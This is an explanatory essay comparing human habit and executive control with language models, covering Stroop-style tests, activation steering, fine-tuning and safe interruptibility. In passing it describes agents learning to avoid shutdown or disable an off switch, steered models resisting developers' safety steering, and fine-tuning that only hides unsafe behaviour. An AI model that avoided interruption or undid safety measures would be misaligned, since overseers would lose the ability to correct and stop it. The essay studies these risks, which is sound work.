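Models that accept images can do a Stroop task much closer to the original. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, found that leading models failed at it as the list of words grew longer. The following figures are from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test*. When the words conflicted with their colours, OpenAI's GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in a list of five words, 57% with ten, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 76% right with 20 words. People stay about 95% accurate even in tests that last up to an hour.

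Conflict between the words and their colours must have contributed to the errors, because both models named colours better when the words matched or were neutral. A long list is also difficult because a model has to keep its place and match each colour to the right word. But both models read the words fairly accurately, and losing their place can't easily explain the difference in colour naming.

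*AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, describes a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten color words printed in conflicting colors, with no instructions. It recognized the Stroop test but got only seven words right. This resembles the behavior of Badre's patients, who could state a rule while breaking it, although nobody had given the model a rule to follow.

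Patel and colleagues conclude that *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, lack executive control. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much the processing of each token draws on the others. Patel told PsyPost, in *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test*, that this mechanism made the Stroop task a fitting test, because executive control is one of three systems that make up human attention. However, the shared name doesn't mean that the two kinds of attention do the same job.

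The conclusion also goes further than the results, because a model that names 91% of the colours in a short list can evidently favour colour over word to some extent. Neuroscience News reports that two next-generation models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also failed on longer lists. Both date from 2025, and newer models may perform differently.

Other experiments with images have had mixed results on whether models favour reading. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, and found that they were much more likely to choose the word than its colour when the two conflicted. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025), however, 37 of 43 models were about equally accurate at naming the colour and reading the word, with a difference of less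 than five percentage points. Only four strongly favoured the word. Conflict still made the models less accurate, but a model that does both tasks equally well shows no sign of the imbalance that makes reading look habitual in people.

There is some evidence of a process that helps models deal with conflict. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, found that 12 of 13 models did better on a conflicting trial if the previous trial had also been a conflicting one. People show the same pattern in the flanker task, though repeated stimuli can produce it without any change in control. Models may also improve simply because the previous trial, if it is still in the prompt, shows how to answer when word and colour disagree.

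Hu's other result doesn't depend on the order of the trials. Hu found a group of internal features that responded to conflict in a model with four billion parameters. When Hu switched them off, the model made more errors on conflicting trials but performed almost as well as before on matching ones. The features seem to help this model cope with conflict, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that transformers lack this capacity. Other models may not have similar features.

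### When "doctor" means "forest"

A better test of habit would use an association the model learned in training and measure how strong it is. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, did this with redefined words. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must give a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. The right answer is "forest", and the familiar distractor is "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with few relevant associations, such as "class". Both prompts have the same two possible answers, so any difference should come from the redefined word.

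Wang scores each prompt by how strongly the model favours the new answer over the familiar one:

*S* = log P(new answer) − log P(familiar answer)

The logarithms are natural, so a score of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the new answer's advantage by about 2.7. Interference is the average score for the control prompts minus the score for the conflicting prompt:

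interference = average *S*(control) − *S*(conflict)

Wang gives these scores for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a model from Google with about two billion parameters. The last column converts them into ratios.

| Word defined as "forest" | *S* | How many times likelier "forest" is than "hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 8.03 | About 3,000 |
| "class" | 16.78 | About 19 million |
| Average of six control words | 16.64 | About 17 million |

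The interference score is 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61. The old meaning has greatly reduced the advantage of "forest", but "forest" is still about 3,000 times more likely than "hospital", so the model hasn't made an error. Like the switch cost in people, the score can show the influence of a familiar response even when it doesn't cause an error. Wang compared only two possible answers, so the score doesn't measure how often a model would write something else.

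This example shows much more interference than usual. Wang tested 11 models with one to nine billion parameters on 176 redefinitions in four differently worded prompts. Average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 across the models, so the old meaning typically cut the new answer's advantage by a factor of about 4 to 15. Larger models and models with additional training in following instructions tended to show less interference.

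Wang then asked whether stronger associations interfere more. To measure an association's strength, Wang used a prompt without any redefinition, such as "a word related to doctor is", and calculated how strongly the model favoured "hospital" over "forest".

| Type of redefinition | Example | Average interference | Extra interference per point of association strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | 3.97 | 0.20 |
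| Technical | "thread" means "process" | 2.54 | 0.19 |
| Word with several meanings | "jaguar" means "car" | 2.66 | 0.15 |
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | 1.16 | 0.03 (not reliable) |

In the first three rows, stronger associations came with more interference, as we would expect of a habit. For an arbitrary redefinition, an association ten points stronger came with about two more points of interference. This relationship held after Wang controlled for differences such as how common the words were, but it is a correlation, because Wang didn't train the associations. Training two copies of a model, one with many examples of a pairing and the other with few, would be closer to the experiments that compare overtrained rats with moderately trained ones.

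Opposites are an exception, for uncertain reasons. The prompts for opposites asked for "a synonym of" the redefined word, while the others asked for "a word related to" it, and Wang acknowledges that this difference may matter. Opposites are also closely associated already, so a model trained on text that pairs "small" with "big" thousands of times may need less help connecting them than connecting "doctor" with "forest".

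### Restoring the new answer

Wang also tried to undo the interference from inside the model with *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Wang copied activity from a control prompt into the matching conflict prompt at three places: the redefined word, its new meaning, and the later question, where the word appears again. All the items were opposites, and the five models had one or two billion parameters.

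Patching all three places restored 92% to 106% of the advantage the new answer had lost. The best pair, which left out the new meaning, restored 59% to 89% at the same point in the network.

In another version, Wang kept the patches at the two occurrences of the redefined word but took the activity for the new meaning from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases. On average, every model favoured the new answer less with these patches than with none. The table gives the average changes in one model, Gemma-2-2B, in the raw scores from which the model calculates its probabilities.

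| Source of the activity for the new meaning | New answer | Familiar answer | New answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same item | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 |
| A different item | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

The second patch weakened the familiar answer more than the first patch did, but it weakened the new answer even more. Weakening the familiar answer was therefore not enough to restore the new answer's advantage. The new answer also had to keep its support.

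This seems to only partly favour biased competition, Miller and Cohen's view that control works by supporting the weaker response. Almost all of the improvement in the first row comes from the drop in the familiar answer, while the new answer barely rises. A supporter of inhibition could reasonably cite that row, although the other row fits biased competition better.

The result in the second row may simply come from patching in activity for the wrong word, such as "cold" where the prompt said "big", because a different item usually has a different new meaning. Wang suggests ruling this out by taking the replacement from an item with the same new meaning. Stronger associations also did not reliably cause more interference for opposites, so the experiment can't explain why they did for other redefinitions. Like silencing a rat's infralimbic cortex, patching changes the system from outside,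 so it doesn't show how a model gives the new answer without intervention.

### A good memory and poor control

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found that a good memory for the prompt was not enough to make language models good at following instructions. A model's instructions stay in the prompt while it answers, whereas the driver's plan to buy fish can fade from her mind. The six models tested, which had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, could repeat a list of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. In the flanker task, however, the models were only 40% to 60% accurate on conflicting trials, compared with 93% to 96% in earlier experiments with people. Even when the models answered correctly, conflict lowered the probability they assigned to the correct answer.

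In terms of the toy Stroop example, the task signal may be present but too weak. The experiment doesn't establish this, because de Langis and colleagues measured only the models' answers, not their internal activity. A model might also have trouble finding the middle letter of a row, even when no surrounding letter prompts a different answer. That can't be the only problem, since accuracy was much higher when the surrounding letters called for the same response as the middle one. But those trials can't rule it out as part of the problem, because a model that picks the wrong letter on them still gives the right response.

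The models also did badly at the Wisconsin card sorting task, in which the rule changes without warning. Depending on the instructions, they sorted between 12% and 52% of the cards correctly, compared with 77% for healthy adults in an earlier study. At most 10% of the models' answers followed the previous rule, compared with 12% for the adults, so most of their errors did not come from sticking to an old rule. The models had never learned the rules well enough to have much to override, even though some prompts spelled out a strategy.

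### Does written reasoning help?

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps could help a model override a familiar answer, because it predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output. Restating the instruction and identifying the middle letter first may make the correct response more likely, but starting with the familiar answer may make the model more likely to repeat it.

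de Langis and colleagues found a large benefit in the flanker task:

| Model | Matching trials | Conflicting trials |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 94.4% | 47.1% |
| The same size, with written reasoning | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 91.7% | 63.8% |
| The same size, with written reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% |

Training may explain some of the improvement in the first pair. The reasoning version of Llama was trained on written reasoning from another model, DeepSeek-R1, so the two versions differed in their training as well as in whether they wrote before answering. The second comparison is better because de Langis and colleagues describe it as a test of Qwen with reasoning switched on and off.

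To get this benefit, the models often wrote thousands of tokens to solve a problem that people solve in less than half a second. They wrote just as much on matching trials as on conflicting ones. Under the expected value of control theory, we would expect less effort on the easier, matching trials.

Written reasoning helped much less with card sorting. The reasoning version of Llama sorted 14% to 30% of the cards correctly, depending on the prompt, which was no better than the ordinary version's 28% to 33%. A reasoning version of Qwen scored 22% to 53%, compared with 30% to 39% for an older model of similar size. The reasoning often exceeded the 30,000-token limit, and some of it described cards that did not exist. In one case, a model wrote that its last choice had been correct and then questioned whether the rule had changed, although its instructions were to keep a rule that worked. This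 is nearly the opposite of a habit, because the model was too ready to abandon the right response.

Reasoning may still sometimes help when a model has to keep track of changing information. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, a model has to decide whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Only the three models that reasoned in writing both passed a basic test of this skill and reached a balanced accuracy of 80%. Perhaps a visible list of letters is easier to reason about than a hidden rule, but the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

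None of these experiments tests whether written reasoning can also entrench a familiar answer. Wang's redefinitions would suit such a test because they come with a measure of each association's strength. An experimenter could give the same model the "doctor" prompt and begin its reasoning either with the glossary's definition or with a remark about where doctors usually work. If the second opening made "hospital" more likely than it was with no reasoning, and the effect was largest for the strongest associations, the written reasoning would have strengthened the answer that the model was told to set aside.

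## How can learned behaviour in an AI system be overridden or changed?

If a prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and a language model still answers "hospital", its developers can respond in three ways. They can interrupt the model, push its internal activity towards a different answer, or train it further so that it answers differently in future. These options loosely correspond to cancelling, modifying and recalibrating a habit.

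Some researchers compare control in AI systems with control in the brain. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a scheme for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) based on how people check an action against their rules before acting. It cites people with prefrontal damage who know a rule but don't apply it, as evidence that storing rules isn't enough. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model's failure to refuse a harmful request as a shift from control to "procedural execution". One can extend these comparisons by likening the interruption of an AI system to cancelling an automatic action and further training to recalibrating it, though neither match is exact.

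### How activation steering works

An instruction in the prompt is the simplest way to modify a response, but the model may not follow it. *Activation steering* changes the network's internal activity directly while it runs. At each layer of a transformer, a long list of numbers, the activations, represents each token. Many behaviours seem to correspond to a direction in these numbers, so moving the activations that way makes the behaviour more likely. Researchers usually find and use a direction in four steps:

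1. They run the model on examples that show the behaviour and average the activations at one layer.
2. They do the same for examples that don't show it.
3. They subtract the second average from the first, which gives the direction *v*.
4. They add a multiple of *v* at that layer while the model responds to a new prompt.

If *h* is the original activity and *a* is the strength of steering, the new activity is:

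*h*′ = *h* + *av*

A positive *a* strengthens the behaviour and a negative *a* weakens it. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) uses this method to steer a model between languages. It averages the activations for Wikipedia documents in each language and subtracts one average from the other. It uses languages with different scripts so that a single token shows whether the steering worked.

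Here is an invented example with only two numbers per token, where real models have thousands. Suppose the activations average (5, 2) for concise answers and (2, 4) for long ones. The direction for concision is then (5 − 2, 2 − 4) = (3, −2). If a new prompt produces the activity (2, 3), steering changes it as follows:

| Strength *a* | New activity *h*′ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | None |
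| 0.5 | (3.5, 2) | More concise |
| 1 | (5, 1) | Much more concise |
| −0.5 | (0.5, 4) | Longer |

Suppose later layers use the second number to determine how expert the answer sounds. That number happened to be lower in the concise examples, so steering towards concision also makes the model sound less expert. The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets of examples, including those the researcher doesn't care about.

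### Steering and the task signal

The formula resembles the task signal in the toy Stroop example, which adds 4 to the colour unit. Both add activity without changing any connections, so the habit remains when they stop. When the task signal is on, the ink colour still determines the answer. Similarly, a direction for concision doesn't determine what the answer is about, but a direction for cookery terms pushes the model towards particular content even if the question is about something else.

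The larger difference is where the activity comes from. In Miller and Cohen's theory, the brain produces the task signal itself and learns when to do so. In steering, a researcher usually chooses the direction and its strength, and adds it at every token whether or not there is anything to override. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026), which presents a model of memory in the brain, argues that top-down control must be an integral part of the brain, because otherwise a theory leaves the hard problems to a homunculus. In steering, the researcher fills that role. Steering can show that certain activity affects behaviour, but not how a model would produce that activity when needed.

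An instruction is closer to the task signal in this respect, because the model itself turns the text into internal activity. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reports that models can sometimes shift their own activations along a chosen direction when prompted to, and that the effect grew with more examples in the prompt. This is some evidence that a model can produce the relevant activity without anyone adding it, although the request still comes from outside.

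### Character traits as directions

In Anthropic's 2025 study of *persona vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues applied this method to character traits. The traits included evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), and the models included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Researchers start with a written description of a trait, instruct the model to show the trait in one set of answers and avoid it in another, then take the difference between the average activations of the two sets (Zeng, Emami and Choi, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, 2026). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can use the vectors to monitor a model, or subtract them to suppress traits picked up in training.

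Zeng and colleagues extended the method to 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They used gpt-oss-20b to score each trait from 0 to 100 in both models, so gpt-oss-20b also judged its own answers. They called a trait *natural* if it scored at least 70 without steering and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. They called it *steerable* if it started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10. Steering amplified 28 traits in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

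Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from a model's defaults. This is probably partly because a trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points. They also only added the steering vectors, so anyone who wants to suppress an ingrained behaviour would still need to test whether subtracting a vector weakens a default trait.

Strong steering can also damage the whole answer. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering worked at least as well as prompting for personality traits but much less well for imitating public figures, which requires knowledge. Steered answers were less coherent, with an average score of 49.3 compared with about 88 for prompting, and they often drifted from the question. This differs from failing to override a habit, because the model may give neither the old response nor a useful new one.

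### Side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering a model towards one behaviour also changes others. They steered three models towards each of about 50 behaviours, using only strengths that kept the text readable, and had a separate model score every answer on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects don't simply come from disturbing the network.

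One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation. Other effects were harder to predict. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The similarity between two directions, which researchers often use to predict side effects, can't account for this difference because it is the same whichever direction comes first. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

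Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a direction would spread through the later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. They correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the side effects they had flagged as major. This helps in deciding what to test, but many of the predictions were still wrong.

A newer method, *preventative steering*, adds the vector only during training. Suppose developers have to fine-tune a model on data that would make it more sycophantic. If they add the sycophancy vector during training, the vector already supplies the trait, so training changes the weights less to produce it. They then remove the vector before using the model. This combines two of the three operations, because modifying the model's activity during training affects what it learns. Chen and Andy Arditi recommended the method because it preserved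 scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which addresses the worry that steering reduces a model's general ability.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether preventative steering also left safety unchanged. They trained three models on examples of hallucination, with and without the steering vector, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

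| Model | Harmful compliance without the vector | With the strongest vector | Hallucination score with the strongest vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination, the trait it was supposed to control. But it may not have made the models safer than they were before training. Tang and colleagues suspect that the hallucination data weakens refusals and that the vector mostly prevented this.

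With a sycophancy vector, the changes were small and inconsistent. In Llama, harmful compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another test. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the experimenters changed the strength of a vector, so a test of general ability would not have revealed any of these changes in compliance. Each result comes from a single training run, so small changes like those in Llama could be noise.

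Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors while the original models answered. This reduced both traits to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except that it fell to 40% when they steered Llama away from hallucination. They didn't measure MMLU in this condition, so the results don't show how much knowledge a finished model loses when researchers steer it this way.

### Models that correct themselves while steered

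A steered model sometimes returns to its original task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate probabilities, while boosting an internal feature for an unrelated topic. They set the strength of the boost so that first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average.

Llama-3.3-70B was steered with a feature for body positions while it explained probability. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again, even though the steering continued. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still brought in a law of optics.

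Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and about half of these restarts improved the answer, so the model successfully corrected itself 3.8% of the time. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. The measure counts only corrections that a model puts into words, so it misses cases where the model returns to the question without saying so.

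McKenzie and colleagues compare this with top-down attention in the brain, which detects distractions and redirects processing towards a goal. One of their experiments weakens the parallel. They took the beginnings of off-topic answers and gave them to the same model, without steering, as though it had just written them. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of the restarts succeeded. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts succeeded.

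Off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a restart, even if the model detects nothing wrong with its internal activity. Similarly, a driver might realise her mistake when she sees her own street, without having felt any conflict at the junction. McKenzie and colleagues accept this explanation for the restart itself and call the parallel with attention suggestive.

McKenzie and colleagues see stronger evidence of resistance in what follows a restart. With steering on, answers scored 8.7 for relevance. When the researchers supplied an on-topic beginning, the steered continuation scored 30.4, while the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. An on-topic beginning would therefore explain only about half of the improvement. However, they define this kind of resistance as a restart that improves the answer. If they chose the 447 episodes on that basis, they compared successful corrections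 with continuations not selected for success, which would exaggerate the difference.

When McKenzie and colleagues switched off 26 features inside the model that are associated with self-correction, the share of answers in which it restarted fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Switching off random features did not reduce successful corrections. These results are some evidence that the 26 features help cause restarts, but most restarts still happened without them.

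Making models restart was easier than making them correct themselves well. An instruction to stop and get back on track raised Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate to 31.7%, but each restart was about as likely to succeed as before. Training a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also taught it to restart more often, but not more successfully.

Self-correction could protect a model against harmful steering, but it could also interfere with steering that developers use for safety. These results give no evidence that a model can distinguish between the two.

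### Does fine-tuning remove a behaviour or cover it?

Steering works only while the researcher is adding the vector. *Fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's weights, so it seems closer to recalibrating a habit. But fine-tuning could remove the old behaviour or only prevent it from appearing.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small models whose abilities they knew in advance. In one case, they built a model to count one letter and fine-tuned it to count another. Suppose the first letter is A, the second is B, and every training example contains exactly two more Bs than As. The model can then get every example right by counting the As and adding 2. If the pattern were broken, with three As and four Bs, this method would give 5 instead of 4.

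Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*. In their experiments, fine-tuning rarely altered the original ability and usually added a small transformation on top of it. A little more training on the original kind of data quickly revived the old ability, and they found a similar revival in language models trained on simple children's stories. They warned that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose.

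*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) also found that a model can fail at a task while retaining most of the knowledge it needs. When researchers trained a model on a second task, its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. After they briefly retrained it on half of the first task's data, its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. The model could not have learned the tested half from the retraining data, so most of that knowledge must have survived.

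Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that fine-tuning can remove what a model has learned, but only long after the behaviour disappears. They trained models on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in, for example, six equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six, without penalising the others.

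The models soon stopped producing the three missing expansions. But long afterwards, they still represented a missing expansion in almost the same way as its permitted equivalents, and could still use it to predict what came next. These representations began to break down only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues propose that the two changes have different causes. The training examples consistently push the model away from the missing expansions, so the change in its weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, *t*. Later, the pushes vary randomly from one batch of examples to the next and partly cancel out, so the change grows only with the square root of *t*. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, then:

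consistent push: change ∝ η*t*, so the time needed ∝ 1/η

random drift: change ∝ η√*t*, so the time needed ∝ 1/η²

Tripling the learning rate should therefore make the behaviour disappear in a third of the time and the representations break down in a ninth of the time. Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates, and the results fitted both predictions. In another test, they stopped training from suppressing the missing expansions further once these had become unlikely enough. The representations still broke down on the same schedule, which is good evidence that continued suppression wasn't the cause.

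A small model trained on English and French showed a similar sequence. When it was fine-tuned on English alone, it almost stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. It recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before this deterioration began, but relearned it much less easily afterwards. The evidence from larger models is weaker, since Luo and colleagues found this delay between losing the output and losing the representations in only some of their tests of models that write code.

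Fine-tuning mostly hides a behaviour at first and may later remove what supports it. That removal is a by-product of the weights drifting, and nothing in the process directs it at the unwanted behaviour. Keeping the weights close to their original values could prevent the removal entirely.

### How far the comparison with extinction goes

When a rat's response is extinguished, it also disappears from behaviour before the learning behind it does. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons in language models that learn to suppress a piece of knowledge instead of removing it. This resembles the usual explanation of extinction, in which an animal learns something new that holds back the old response. The parallel is an interpretation, since the experiments on models did not involve withholding a reward.

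Psychologists also look for *savings*, meaning that someone relearns a forgotten skill faster than a beginner would learn it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies this test to speech models by retraining them on a language from early in their training and counting the steps they need. Models that had switched languages needed fewer steps than models new to the language, so some trace of it remained. For both models and habits, a savings test is a better way to tell whether learning has been erased than checking whether the behaviour has stopped.

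A delay alone can produce spontaneous recovery in rats, but not in a finished AI model, because the model's weights don't change while it sits unused. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) simulated extinction in simplified transformers, with an interval before the final test, and found no meaningful recovery in 60 trained models. The largest average rise was 0.29% of the original response.

Renewal, the return of a response in different surroundings, has a closer counterpart in AI systems. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed reappeared when researchers reworded the prompt. As with the rats, testing only in the training context would have missed these abilities.

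Some apparent relapses have other causes. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes models whose training had made them less likely to follow cues in a prompt. After 125 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, they followed cues more often, but so did the original model, which had never had the earlier training. In one of the two families of models, Gemma, subtracting this general increase left no reliable relapse. Comparing only the trained models before and after fine-tuning would have made an effect of the fine-tuning look like the return of an old behaviour.

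*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data can also erase a behaviour that developers trained on purpose, even when general ability stays intact. Recalibration can therefore be temporary whether it removes an unwanted behaviour or adds a wanted one, so developers need to repeat their tests after every round of training.

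### Interrupting an agent that learns

An operator can cancel an AI system's behaviour by stopping the system, without giving it a new answer or changing its weights. But a system that learns from its rewards may also learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. It rains half of the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes now earns 0.5 on average, which gives the robot an unintended incentive to stay inside, even though carrying boxes is still the more important job. In another setting, the same incentive to avoid being stopped could lead an agent to disable its off switch.

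Whether the robot learns this lesson depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*, both add the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next, but they choose a different next action:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, going outside earns nothing by itself, and the robot considers only its next job. Carrying a box has a value of 1, and shutting down has a value of 0.

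| Method | Value of going outside | Value of sorting inside | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.6 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45 | 0.6 | Stay inside |

Q-learning leaves the shutdowns out of its estimates because shutting down is never the best next action. Sarsa averages them in because they are what the robot did. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. They also show that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible by having it update its estimate after an interruption with an action it would have chosen itself, instead of the one the operator imposed.

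The proof depends on treating an interruption as a change in the robot's own action. If the shutdown were instead treated as an event in the environment, Q-learning would count the lost reward as a result of trying to carry the box, and could also learn to stay inside. The robot also needs to keep exploring, so the operator can't interrupt it every time while it is learning. The guarantee covers only the long run, so the robot may still avoid some interruptions before then.

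A Sarsa robot that stays inside on a dry day resembles the people in stop-signal experiments who slow down in case they hear a tone. But those people have to detect the tone and cancel the key press themselves, whereas an operator stops the robot by pressing a button. The theory of safe interruptibility therefore describes what an agent learns from being interrupted, and has no equivalent of the stop process or its reaction time.

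A current language model is mechanically easy to stop because it produces one token at a time and the program running it can stop after any of them. But if the model controls other software, stopping it won't recall an email it has already sent. It is harder to establish whether training has taught such an agent to avoid being stopped. The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa assume a limited set of situations that the agent can keep revisiting, which hardly describes open-ended work on a computer. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether every learning method can be made safe, including those that adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers often use such methods to train language models.

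Answering this question for these agents requires experiments. A researcher could give the same agent tasks with and without a chance of interruption, make some interruptions lower its score, and check whether it changes its plans to avoid them. The agent should also face interruptions unlike those in its training, since good behaviour in familiar tests could be another wrapper.
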